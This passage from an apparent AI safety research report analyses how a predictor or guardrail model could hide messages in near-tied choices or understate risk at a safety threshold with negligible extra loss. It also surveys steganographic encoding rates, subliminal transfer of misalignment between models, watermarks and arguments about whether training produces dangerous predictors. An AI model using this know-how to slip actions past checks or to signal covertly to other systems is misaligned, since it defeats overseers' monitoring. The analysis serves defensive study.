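| 50.1/49.9 | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 |
| 51/49 | 0.0002 | 10,000 |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 99 |
| 90/10 | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| 99/1 | 0.64 | 3.1 |

Displacing a 90% favourite adds about 1,800 times as much loss as displacing a 51% favourite. But the added loss never goes much above 0.693 nats, even for a near-certain answer, because the predictor only has to make the other answer slightly more likely than the favourite.

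With k near-equal continuations, the predictor can rank any of them first, so each choice can carry log₂ k bits. Suppose one of the ten suppliers has an honest probability of 10.9% and the other nine have 9.9% each. Ranking one of the nine first adds 0.00024 nats to the expected log loss. A random message requires this nine times in ten, and each choice carries 3.32 bits, so the predictor can send about 15,000 bits per nat of added loss.

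A reader who knows the honest rankings can recover even more bits per nat if reversals are rare. In a series of 1,024 choices at 51/49, the predictor could reverse one and encode the message in its position. That sends ten bits for 0.0002 nats, or 50,000 bits per nat.

### Decisions at a threshold

Suppose a safety check blocks an action when the predicted probability of harm reaches 1%, much like the guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. If the predictor's honest estimate is 1.01% and it reports 0.99%, the action goes ahead, and the excess log loss is about two millionths of a nat. If it reports just under 1% for a riskier action, the excess is 0.004 nats when the honest estimate is 2%, 0.14 nats at 10%, and 1.6 nats at 50%.

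A small change in a predicted probability can reverse a yes-or-no decision only when the probability was already close to the threshold, which limits the expected harm from each reversal. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives the expected loss from a wrong threshold decision as the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the stakes. Suppose a harmless action earns $100,000 and a harmful one costs $9.9 million. The stakes are the sum of the two, $10 million, and the threshold is the break-even risk of 1%. Wrongly allowing an action with a 1.01% risk loses $1,000 on average. At a 50% risk, the same mistake loses $4.9 million on average.

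Small losses can still add up over many actions. If the predictor reports 0.99% instead of 1.01% for a million such actions, the total excess log loss is only two nats. But the check lets through about 10,100 harmful actions that it would have blocked, and the net loss is $1 billion.

When a two-way decision picks the outcome the predictor rates more likely, a lemma in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) implies that an average excess log loss of L nats can raise the error rate by at most √(2L). An average excess of 0.0002 nats thus allows two extra percentage points of error, the same increase as when every choice is 51/49 and the predictor always picks the less likely outcome. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) proves a similar bound for any decision threshold.

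These bounds cover only the harms the decision rule takes into account. Two suppliers can be equally likely to be the right answer even though one would give the predictor's developer a kickback. Switching which supplier ranks first has almost no effect on accuracy but may matter a great deal to the buyer.

Changing the scoring rule wouldn't much increase the penalty for reversing a near-tie. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, the error in the reported probabilities can't shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. The Brier score, summed over both outcomes, also gives an excess loss of 0.0002 for the reversal at 51/49. Adding a penalty for wrong top-ranked answers would make the excess loss proportional to the gap instead of its square, but it would still approach zero as the gap closed.

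### Near-ties that rounding decides

Rounding in computer hardware already settles many near-ties by accident. A language model gives each token a raw score called a logit, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can change a logit slightly. On a busy server, the order often depends on how many other requests are in the same batch.

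In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the software picked the top-ranked token at every step. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

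Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems with 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. The answers diverged on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. At one point of divergence, the top-ranked word changed from "know" (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") in one run to "have" (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know") in another. If the first probabilities were the model's actual estimates, reporting the second would add about 0.002 nats to its expected log loss.

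Individual tokens change much less often than answers do. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that changing the batch size altered 0.3–1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the answers had diverged. At a rate of 0.5% per token, 63% of 200-token answers would contain at least one change if the changes were independent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that after a single changed token, the rest of the answer usually diverges from the original.

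Most of the changes occur where the gap between the top two tokens is very small. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, a slightly more precise 16-bit format, and found that 49–100% of answers diverged, depending on the model and task. When they tested one small model on 100 maths problems, 59 answers diverged. At the point of divergence, the top two tokens were exactly tied in 30 cases, and their logits differed by at least 0.001 in the other 29. With a different model, 19 of 100 final answers were right in only one format, although overall accuracy was almost the same, at 27% and 28%.

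In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the logit gap between the top two tokens at 32,640 positions in ordinary text. Changing the batch size reversed the order of those tokens at 62 positions, all among the 1,405 where the gap was below 0.05. If we treat the model's probabilities as correct, deliberately reversing the order at all 1,405 positions would add less than 0.44 nats in total to the expected log loss.

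Rounding also limits how small a gap a sender can rely on. In that FP16 test, a logit gap of 0.1 would have survived every change of batch. Creating such a gap at an honest tie adds 0.00125 nats, so a sender who needed every bit to arrive intact would get about 800 bits per nat. Typical rounding differences were eight times as large in BF16, so the sender would need wider gaps and get fewer bits per nat.

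Accidental errors reverse far fewer rankings than a deliberate tilt could. Across hundreds of compressed and perturbed models, Felicio found that the number of changed top choices was typically 16% of the maximum that the total variation allowed. Most accidental error falls on tokens with a wide gap between the top two choices, where it doesn't change the ranking. If gaps are evenly spread near zero, a predictor that reversed the closest choices first would reach about 71% of the maximum.

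The same accidents affect whether a model answers a harmful request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared small models' answers under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes, but a human reviewer judged only 17 to be real, which implies a real-change rate of about 0.16%. A larger comparison of 15 models found 159 switches from compliance to refusal and 81 in the other direction. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports much higher average switching rates of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

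An auditor who reruns a prompt and gets a different answer at a near-tie can't tell from the text alone whether rounding or a deliberate tilt caused the change.

### Fixed tie-breaking and exact reruns

One response is to break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the supplier whose name comes first in the alphabet. Exact ties occur because BF16 can round nearby logits to the same value. Felicio found them in 0.15–6.21% of steps, with a median of 1.16%. But the rule applies only when the reported probabilities are equal, so a predictor can avoid it by reporting 50.01% for one supplier instead of 50%.

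The operator could also treat every gap below two percentage points as a tie. When the honest probabilities are 50/50, the predictor would then have to report a two-point gap to override alphabetical order, which adds 0.0002 nats. But a tiny tilt can still change the output when the honest gap is just below two points. If alphabetical order favours A and B's honest lead is 1.99 points, for example, raising the reported lead to two points changes the output to B.

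Du and colleagues tested a similar rule. They rounded the logits to the nearest 0.001 when the top two were closer than that, and broke any tie in favour of the token with the lower number. Agreement between BF16 and FP16 on the 100 maths problems stayed at 41%. When they instead recalculated the top candidates' logits in FP32 at those steps, agreement rose to 63%.

Other methods can make answers fully repeatable. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. Kadadekar retested 55 answers that had seemed to change with the batch, and 22 changed again with standard software but none with batch-invariant software. Chu and colleagues recalculate only the steps where the gap between the top choices is small. For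 two models, checking 15–19% of steps made every tested answer repeatable, but a third model needed checks on half of them.

Exact reruns remove accidental variation, but they don't show that the model's ranking is unbiased. If training has produced a small bias toward answer A, every rerun will reproduce it.

Developers can also train a model to avoid near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for small gaps between the top two logits. The share of maths answers that changed with the batch was 38.1%, compared with 53.8% after the same training without the penalty, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap as before. In a test on ordinary text, a penalty that removed a fifth of the fragile steps raised the loss by about 0.022 nats per token, roughly a hundred times the excess loss from reversing a 51/49 choice. If two answers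 are equally likely, widening the gap between them makes the model's probabilities less accurate.

### Lotteries and safety margins

Another option is to decide near-ties at random. Some research funders already do this by accepting the best proposals, rejecting the worst and drawing lots among those in the middle. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, show that the chance of funding then jumps at the boundaries of the middle group. In their example, raising one review by a point lifts a proposal's chance from zero to one third. They propose a lottery in which the chance rises linearly with the score between two cutoffs, and prove that this limits the effect of a small change in a score.

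To apply the same idea to the two suppliers, suppose A's chance of release rises linearly from zero when the predictor reports 45% to one when it reports 55%. Reporting 51% instead of 49% then raises A's chance from 40% to 60%, whereas releasing only the top-ranked supplier would raise it from zero to one. If the honest odds are 50/50, the predictor gets the most bits per nat by reporting 55/45 or 45/55. Each such report sends one bit at a loss of 0.005 nats, or about 200 bits per nat.

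Goldberg and colleagues also prove that smoothness lowers quality, because the lottery sometimes picks the weaker candidate. In a safety check, the lottery would let through some actions that a strict threshold would block. It also brings back the random draw, which could be controlled.

A safety margin increases the loss a predictor incurs by getting a dangerous action approved. If the operator lowers the blocking threshold from 1% to 0.5%, understating an honestly estimated risk of 1.01% enough to pass the check adds about 0.002 nats to the expected log loss, a thousand times as much as before. Bengio and colleagues also set their guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. The reversals that add the least loss now involve actions with a risk of about 0.5%, which the original threshold would have allowed anyway.

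The drawback of lowering the threshold to 0.5% is that the check also blocks actions with risks between 0.5% and 1%. The predictor can still block other actions just as easily by slightly overstating risks that fall just below the new threshold. Blocking can do harm if the action is, say, an urgent medical alert, and Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky. The margin also doesn't stop hidden messages, because a reader who sees which actions with risks near 0.5% go ahead can still learn up to one bit from each.

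## How much room do real language models leave, and do they carry signals in it?

A controlled draw can hide at most as many bits as the text's entropy. In real language models, measured entropy ranges from under one to about six bits per token, depending on the model, the prompt and the training after pretraining.

### Measured entropy

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* had three models continue 1,000 web texts from their first ten words. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (Pang and Bai, 2025) gave three chat models of roughly seven billion parameters questions and prompts from a Chinese social network. Both used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and allowed every token in the vocabulary.

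| Model | Task | Entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Continue a web text | 5.86 |
| OPT-1.3b | Continue a web text | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-7b | Continue a web text | 3.46 |
| Qwen2 | Write a social media post | 3.57 |
| Mistral | Write a social media post | 2.20 |
| Llama 3 | Write a social media post | 1.33 |
| Qwen2 | Answer a question | 2.08 |
| Mistral | Answer a question | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 | Answer a question | 0.69 |

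The models divide text into tokens differently, so their entropies are only roughly comparable. But all three chat models had much lower entropy when answering questions than when writing posts.

A minority of tokens supplies most of the entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, recorded more than a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition maths problems. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672 nats, which is about the entropy of a 60/40 choice. That fifth alone contributes at least 194 bits of entropy to every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, on average. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total.

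The high-entropy tokens are often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". Reinforcement learning changed their positions little. After Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as in the base model.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution, and that most only vary the phrasing. Variation in phrasing suits a hidden message, because a choice between "thus" and "so" can carry one bit without changing the meaning, but it is much less useful for steering the reader.

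*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the two kinds of choice. It divides the vocabulary into scaffolding, such as connectives and formatting, and content. If s is the total probability of the scaffolding tokens, the entropy splits into three parts:

H(p) = h(s) + s H(scaffolding) + (1 − s) H(content)

Here h(s) is the entropy of the choice between the two groups, and the other two terms are the entropies within each group. All three count fully toward the capacity of a controlled draw. But in one of the paper's examples, the token with the higher total entropy had only a sixteenth as much uncertainty about content as the other.

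### Post-training and temperature

After learning to predict text, most models go through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared Llama models before and after this step. They converted entropy into an effective number of next tokens, where 4 means as much uncertainty as four equally likely tokens. Post-training reduced this number by a factor of two to five, or by 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of some answers, it fell from 12 to 1.2, which reduces a token's capacity from 3.6 bits to about a quarter of a bit.

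The reduction is largest when a model continues its own answer. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. A choice between two options with probabilities of about 99.7% and 0.3% has an entropy of 0.02 nats. Chat answers may be easier to predict than web text, which could explain part of the difference. But when five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama showed no such gap.

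An auditor who measures entropy on other people's text would therefore overestimate how much a chat model can hide in its own. Using the median can lead to an underestimate, because capacity depends on the average, which a few uncertain tokens can raise well above the median.

Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as a text gets longer, but Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that it rises in base models, while the log loss on human text stays level or falls slightly. The difference may come from the sampling method. Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens, which together had about 10% of the probability, whereas Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution. They attribute the rise to the model occasionally picking a rare token, which leads it into unfamiliar text where it is less certain of what comes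 next. A sender using a base model without excluding unlikely tokens would gain capacity as the text went on, but the text would also get worse.

Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest continuations even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A 90/10 choice becomes about 99/1, and its entropy falls from 0.47 bits to 0.10. A 60/40 choice becomes about 69/31, and its entropy falls only from 0.97 bits to 0.89. An exactly even choice stays even at any temperature above zero, so lowering the temperature removes much more capacity from lopsided choices than from near-equal ones.

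Cao and colleagues also found that every reduction in temperature they tried, from 0.95 down to 0.8, lowered the entropy of the output and raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning did the same. A deployed chat model therefore already has excess log loss on human text, for reasons unrelated to hidden messages. They prove that a model's entropy could in principle be corrected without raising its log loss, but they consider their procedure impractical.

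### How much of the entropy can a message use?

Several practical schemes hide messages in language-model text without changing the probability of any token. One of them, range coding, treats the message as a single number. A 16-bit message is a number from 0 to 65,535, and the sender divides that range among the candidates for the next token in proportion to their probabilities. If the first candidate has a probability of 65%, it gets the numbers up to about 42,598. A message of 20,219 falls in that interval, so the sender outputs that token and then divides the interval among the candidates for the following token. Each output token multiplies the interval's length by that token's probability, and the sender continues until the interval contains only one whole number.

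Used alone, this procedure slightly distorts the probabilities and reuses the same randomness at every step. To fix this, the paper has the sender shift the number around the current interval before each token, by a random-looking amount that both sender and reader compute from their shared key. The number is then equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, so each token appears with exactly its reported probability. The reader reverses the shifts to recover the message.

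The paper compared this method with four others that also have zero divergence. The table gives the share of the available entropy each one used.

| Method | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range coding | 99.98% | 100.67% | 101.41% |
| SparSamp | 96.76% | 96.08% | 98.12% |
| Discop, sorted | 95.17% | 94.71% | 95.72% |
| Token-by-token coupling | 71.44% | 70.24% | 72.35% |
| Discop, unsorted | 39.31% | 41.08% | 42.99% |

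The values above 100% come from chance variation in a finite sample. Range coding carried 5.93 bits per token with GPT-2, 4.70 with OPT-1.3b and 3.57 with Llama-2-7b, so a 128-bit message took about 36 tokens of Llama-2 text. Discop picks among shifted copies of the distribution and loses capacity when the copies overlap. SparSamp loses some capacity because it spaces out its random numbers to keep different messages from selecting the same token.

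Classifiers trained to recognize the range-coded texts were right 48–53% of the time, and human judges 47–51%, about what guessing would give. But the comparison texts had the same lengths as the texts with messages, so length could not help tell them apart. The sender stopped as soon as the message was complete, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, which a watcher could notice. The guarantee covers the choice of each token but not the decision to stop, so a careful sender would let the model finish its answer.

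Pang and Bai showed that the sender doesn't need to see the probabilities. Their method requires only a model that accepts a random seed and returns a token. It gives each candidate message its own seed, requests one token per seed, and outputs the token returned for the true message. The reader repeats the requests and rules out every candidate whose token doesn't match the output. With the three chat models, the method used 91–94% of the entropy.

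### Ambiguous tokens

The reader receives text, which can be split into tokens in more than one way. "Mistrust" may be one token or "mis" followed by "trust". If the reader's software splits a word differently from the sender's, it computes different probabilities from that point on, and the reader loses the rest of the message.

The simplest remedy is to remove any token that could cause confusion, but this changes the distribution. An earlier method, SyncPool, preserves the distribution by grouping the tokens that could be confused. The message determines the group, and the shared key determines the token within it. Since the reader already knows the key, the choice within the group carries no information.

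Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, measured the loss with Llama 3 continuing English film reviews. With 128 candidate tokens at each step and Discop as the encoder, ignoring the problem gave 2.82 bits per token, but with no guarantee that the reader could decode them. SyncPool carried only 0.95 bits per token. The paper's own method uses the key only to choose between token sequences that look identical so far, and leaves the other choices for the message. It carried 2.66 bits per token, 94% of the original capacity.

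The drawback is that this method had to run the model about 2.4 times for each token in the final text. The loss was smaller in Chinese, where the rate fell from 2.53 bits per token to 1.88 with SyncPool and to 2.38 with the newer method.

### A budget for a 1,000-token answer

Suppose Llama 3 writes a 1,000-token answer with the average entropy that Pang and Bai measured on questions, 0.693 bits per token, or 693 bits in total. Their method used 94% of the entropy with this model, so it could hide about 650 bits in the answer. If ambiguous tokens reduced that capacity in the same proportion as in the English film-review test, about 610 bits would remain with the newer method and 220 with SyncPool.

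A 610-bit message could hold two 256-bit encryption keys, or about 76 characters of plain text. It adds nothing to the log loss, whereas sending it through weak tilts at near-equal choices would add at least 420 nats, or 0.42 nats per token of the answer.

The same answer written as a social media post would have about 1,330 bits of entropy with Llama 3 and 3,570 with Qwen2. Someone who controls the sampling could hide about that much information in the post, but these figures aren't evidence that any model uses this capacity on its own.

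### Why the excess loss is hard to observe

The limit on how much hidden information tilted probabilities can carry depends on the excess log loss. A test measures only the total loss, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits into the entropy of the text and the excess. A total loss of two nats per token could be 1.9 nats of entropy and 0.1 of excess, or 1.6 and 0.4.

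Researchers try to estimate the entropy by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a curve:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches E, the irreducible loss. If the curve has the right form, E is the entropy of the text given the context available to the model.

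The best-known estimate of E comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists it as 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the study's data from a published graph, fitted the same formula and got 1.82. The two estimates describe the same experiments but differ by 0.13 nats per token, or 130 nats over 1,000 tokens.

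The fit is also partly circular, because measuring how the reducible part of the loss shrinks requires a very accurate value of E, which usually comes from the same fit. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out E when fitting six Pythia models changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two.

For computer code, even the form of the curve is in dispute. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to its results. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial irreducible loss, while the newer Farseer formula gave one near zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* argues that zero may be more realistic, because a long enough passage of code appears only once in the training data and so has only one recorded continuation. But the programmer may still have had other choices, just as a coin toss recorded once has a single outcome in the data even though the best forecast for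 it is 50/50.

A more recent paper, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), extrapolated from publicly released models to an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte, given 512 bytes of context. The best model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The entropy can't be higher than a loss a model has achieved, so the paper repeated its calculations with both values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, so these two large models differed by about as much as Kimi-K2-Base differed from the estimated minimum.

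### From excess loss to permitted tilt

Assuming about four bytes per token, the gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the estimated floor is 0.12 nats per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats per token between training runs with different random seeds, for models much smaller than today's.

To convert these figures into tilts, suppose again that one token in ten is an even choice and the context determines the rest. The predictor can then put the excess from all ten tokens into the one even choice. The table gives the strongest tilt this allows and the average information that tilt carries if the predictor uses each choice separately.

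| Excess log loss per token (nats) | What it corresponds to | Tilted odds | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Gap between Kimi-K2-Base and the estimated floor | 98/2 | 85 |
| 0.02 | Variation between training runs | 79/21 | 25 |
| 0.0012 | One hundredth of the gap | 58/42 | 1.8 |

Even if 99% of the gap were ordinary error, the remaining 1% would let the predictor shift every 50/50 choice by eight percentage points. A developer who looked only at the average loss couldn't tell a model that tilts 50/50 choices to 79/21 from one trained with an unlucky random seed.

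An auditor could learn more by comparing two training runs than by checking the average loss. Runs with the same loss would rarely make the same errors, so comparing their probabilities at a particular choice could reveal a 29-point tilt in one of them. The comparison fails if both runs learned the same tilt from their training data. None of these numbers is evidence that a tilt exists. Limited training data and model size explain most of the gap in the fitted curves, and a model has to predict well almost everywhere else to have any of that gap left for signalling.

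### Subliminal learning

Experiments in which one model learns from another's output give the clearest evidence that models' choices carry unintended information. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

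Misalignment passed to students too. In another test, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about maths problems.

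Information theory helps explain how lists of numbers can carry a teacher model's preference. A teacher with a preference for owls assigns slightly different probabilities to the numbers than a teacher without one, and the hidden variable is which teacher wrote the lists. Suppose each list has ten numbers, which makes 100,000 in the training set, and the preference shifts one choice per number from 50% to 51%. A single number then reveals almost nothing, but the whole set contains about 29 bits of evidence, which is more than enough to identify one animal among hundreds.

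Shared starting parameters act as a key that lets the student decode the signal, although nobody chose them for that purpose. The trait generally didn't transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, but they reportedly started training from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a teacher and student that start with the same parameters. If the teacher has taken one small training step, a small step toward imitating its output on any text won't move the student against the teacher's change, and will generally move it in the same direction.

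The effect was less dependable in later experiments. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the tests and added preferences for actors and politicians, a chess task and another model. The results support the original claims, but the transfer varied in strength between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect.

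LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on details of the context, such as whether the same system prompt was present during training and testing, and the researchers describe it as an unstable channel.

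That is good evidence that the number experiments depend heavily on the training method, but it doesn't settle whether the effect can occur without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume LoRA, and they found transfer in a small image classifier that didn't use it. The student was trained on images of random noise to imitate teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits, and it learned to recognize handwritten digits well above chance. But the theorem covers only a very small training step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps in a large model.

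### A few tokens carry most of the trait

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) looked for the tokens responsible for the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues gave several teachers different favourite animals and compared their predictions for the same text. At most positions, the teachers would have picked the same token. They called the rare exceptions divergence tokens. When they left these tokens out of the student's training loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

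The trait transferred even when the teacher always output its top-ranked token. Under that rule, a small shift in the teacher's probabilities can change the text only where the top tokens are nearly tied. The paper doesn't define divergence tokens by how close the probabilities are, but one would expect many of them to occur at these near-ties.

The channel was also fragile in these experiments. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the transfer, but fine-tuning a single early layer of the student could be enough to produce it.

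The researchers gave the teacher a preference, which changed its probabilities on an unrelated task. This doesn't show that the teacher meant to send anything. The resulting tilt is a learned bias that a particular reader can decode. It can matter for safety even if unintended, because developers often train new models on text from older ones, and a filter for harmful content won't remove a bias spread over ordinary numbers. The experiments measure how much a student's behaviour changes, but not how many bits the student received or how much excess log loss the teacher's tilts would add on human text.

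### Watermarks

Watermarks are deliberate signals that let a company recognize text from its own model. Hundreds of millions of words of AI text may already contain them. A distortion-free watermark uses a key to control how each token is drawn, while keeping each token's probability the same when averaged over the possible keys.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes the best-documented example, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to assign a random-looking 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, it draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and outputs the one marked 1. If both have the same mark, it picks between them at random. The full system runs a tournament with many rounds and a new set of marks in each.

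One round leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose supplier A has probability p. Both candidates are A with probability p². Exactly one is A with probability 2p(1 − p), and A then wins half the time because the marks are random. A's total probability of winning is p² + p(1 − p) = p.

Someone with the key can still see a pattern, because tokens marked 1 appear more than half the time. The probability that the winner has a 1 is

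½ + ¼(1 − Σ p(x)²)

The sum is the probability that both candidates are the same token. For an even choice it is one half, so 62.5% of winners have a 1. For a 99/1 choice, only 50.5% do. By the rule of thumb for detectors, recognizing a single-round watermark with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand takes about 220 even choices, or about 140,000 choices at 99/1.

Tokens that carry no signal also make a watermark harder to detect. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are even choices and the context determines the rest, the watermark adds 12.5 ones on average. That is 2.5 standard deviations for a detector that can pick out the even choices, but only 0.8 for one that counts all 1,000 tokens. More rounds strengthen the signal, but they can't mark a token that has only one possible value. Post-training therefore makes watermarks harder to detect for the same reason it reduces the room for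 hidden messages.

Google tested whether users would notice the watermark by applying it to some of the live traffic of its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues compared ratings for nearly 20 million responses with and without the watermark, and found no statistically significant difference in the share rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This shows that the watermark didn't noticeably reduce quality. It doesn't show that the watermark was undetectable without the key, because ratings are a much weaker test than a statistical comparison of the texts.

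The deployment shows that a controlled draw works at the scale of a commercial chatbot. The signal reflects the intent of the company that runs the sampling software, since the model outputs the same probabilities whether the watermark is on or off.

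## Does training toward one correct posterior remove the room for hidden goals?

Unlike a watermark, which a company adds to a text, a hidden goal in the predictor's own probabilities would have to come from training. Scientist AI's designers argue that the right kind of training makes this very unlikely. They claim that a predictor at the lowest possible loss has no freedom in what it reports. They also claim that before that point, dangerous predictors are so rare among those with the same loss that training will almost certainly not produce one. The first claim follows from the mathematics, with a few exceptions. The second depends on how a network's errors are related to each other, which nobody has measured.

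### What a unique optimum settles

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training objectives whose loss is zero only when the network's answers equal the Bayesian posterior. Much of the training data would be synthetic, generated from the system's own model of the world, so more computing power would keep bringing the network closer to the posterior. A predictor that reached it couldn't shift its reported probabilities away from the posterior, but the choice of which continuation to draw could still be controlled.

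The paper makes an exception for questions with impossible premises. The probability of y given a premise x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. The paper therefore proposes excluding such questions. But it also suggests asking what would happen if the AI's answer were deleted unread, so that the answer can't affect the outcome. If that premise contradicts the training data, the loss doesn't determine the answer.

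Real training also stops early. The paper compares searching for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which measures height only at your current location. A theory that the network has never sampled may be missing from its posterior without raising the loss on the samples it was trained on.

Bengio and colleagues show that as the predictor in their 2026 design approaches the posterior, the risk of deploying it behind its guardrail approaches the risk of deploying the honest posterior behind the same guardrail. They assume that this second risk is acceptable. The result also requires the honest estimates of harm to be some distance from the guardrail's cutoff, because a tiny error near the cutoff could reverse a decision.

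### Loss bands

The paper's main theorem covers predictors that haven't reached the minimum. Under its definition, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, calculated from the honest posterior, by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. C_bad limits the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,

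Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In each band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed R_shell × C_bad.

If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is 10¹², the bound is one and rules out nothing. Even a training process that always produced a dangerous predictor would satisfy the theorem, with a C_bad of at least 1/R_shell. The safety case therefore depends on the size of these two numbers, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

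One suggested test is to look for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. This could refute a low estimate of R_shell but not confirm one. If 1,000 independent samples from a band contained no dangerous predictor, we could be 95% confident only that the share was below about 0.3%. Sampling low-loss bands is also hard, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

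To explain why R_shell should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 initially healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the share that make them all is

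0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the same argument with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

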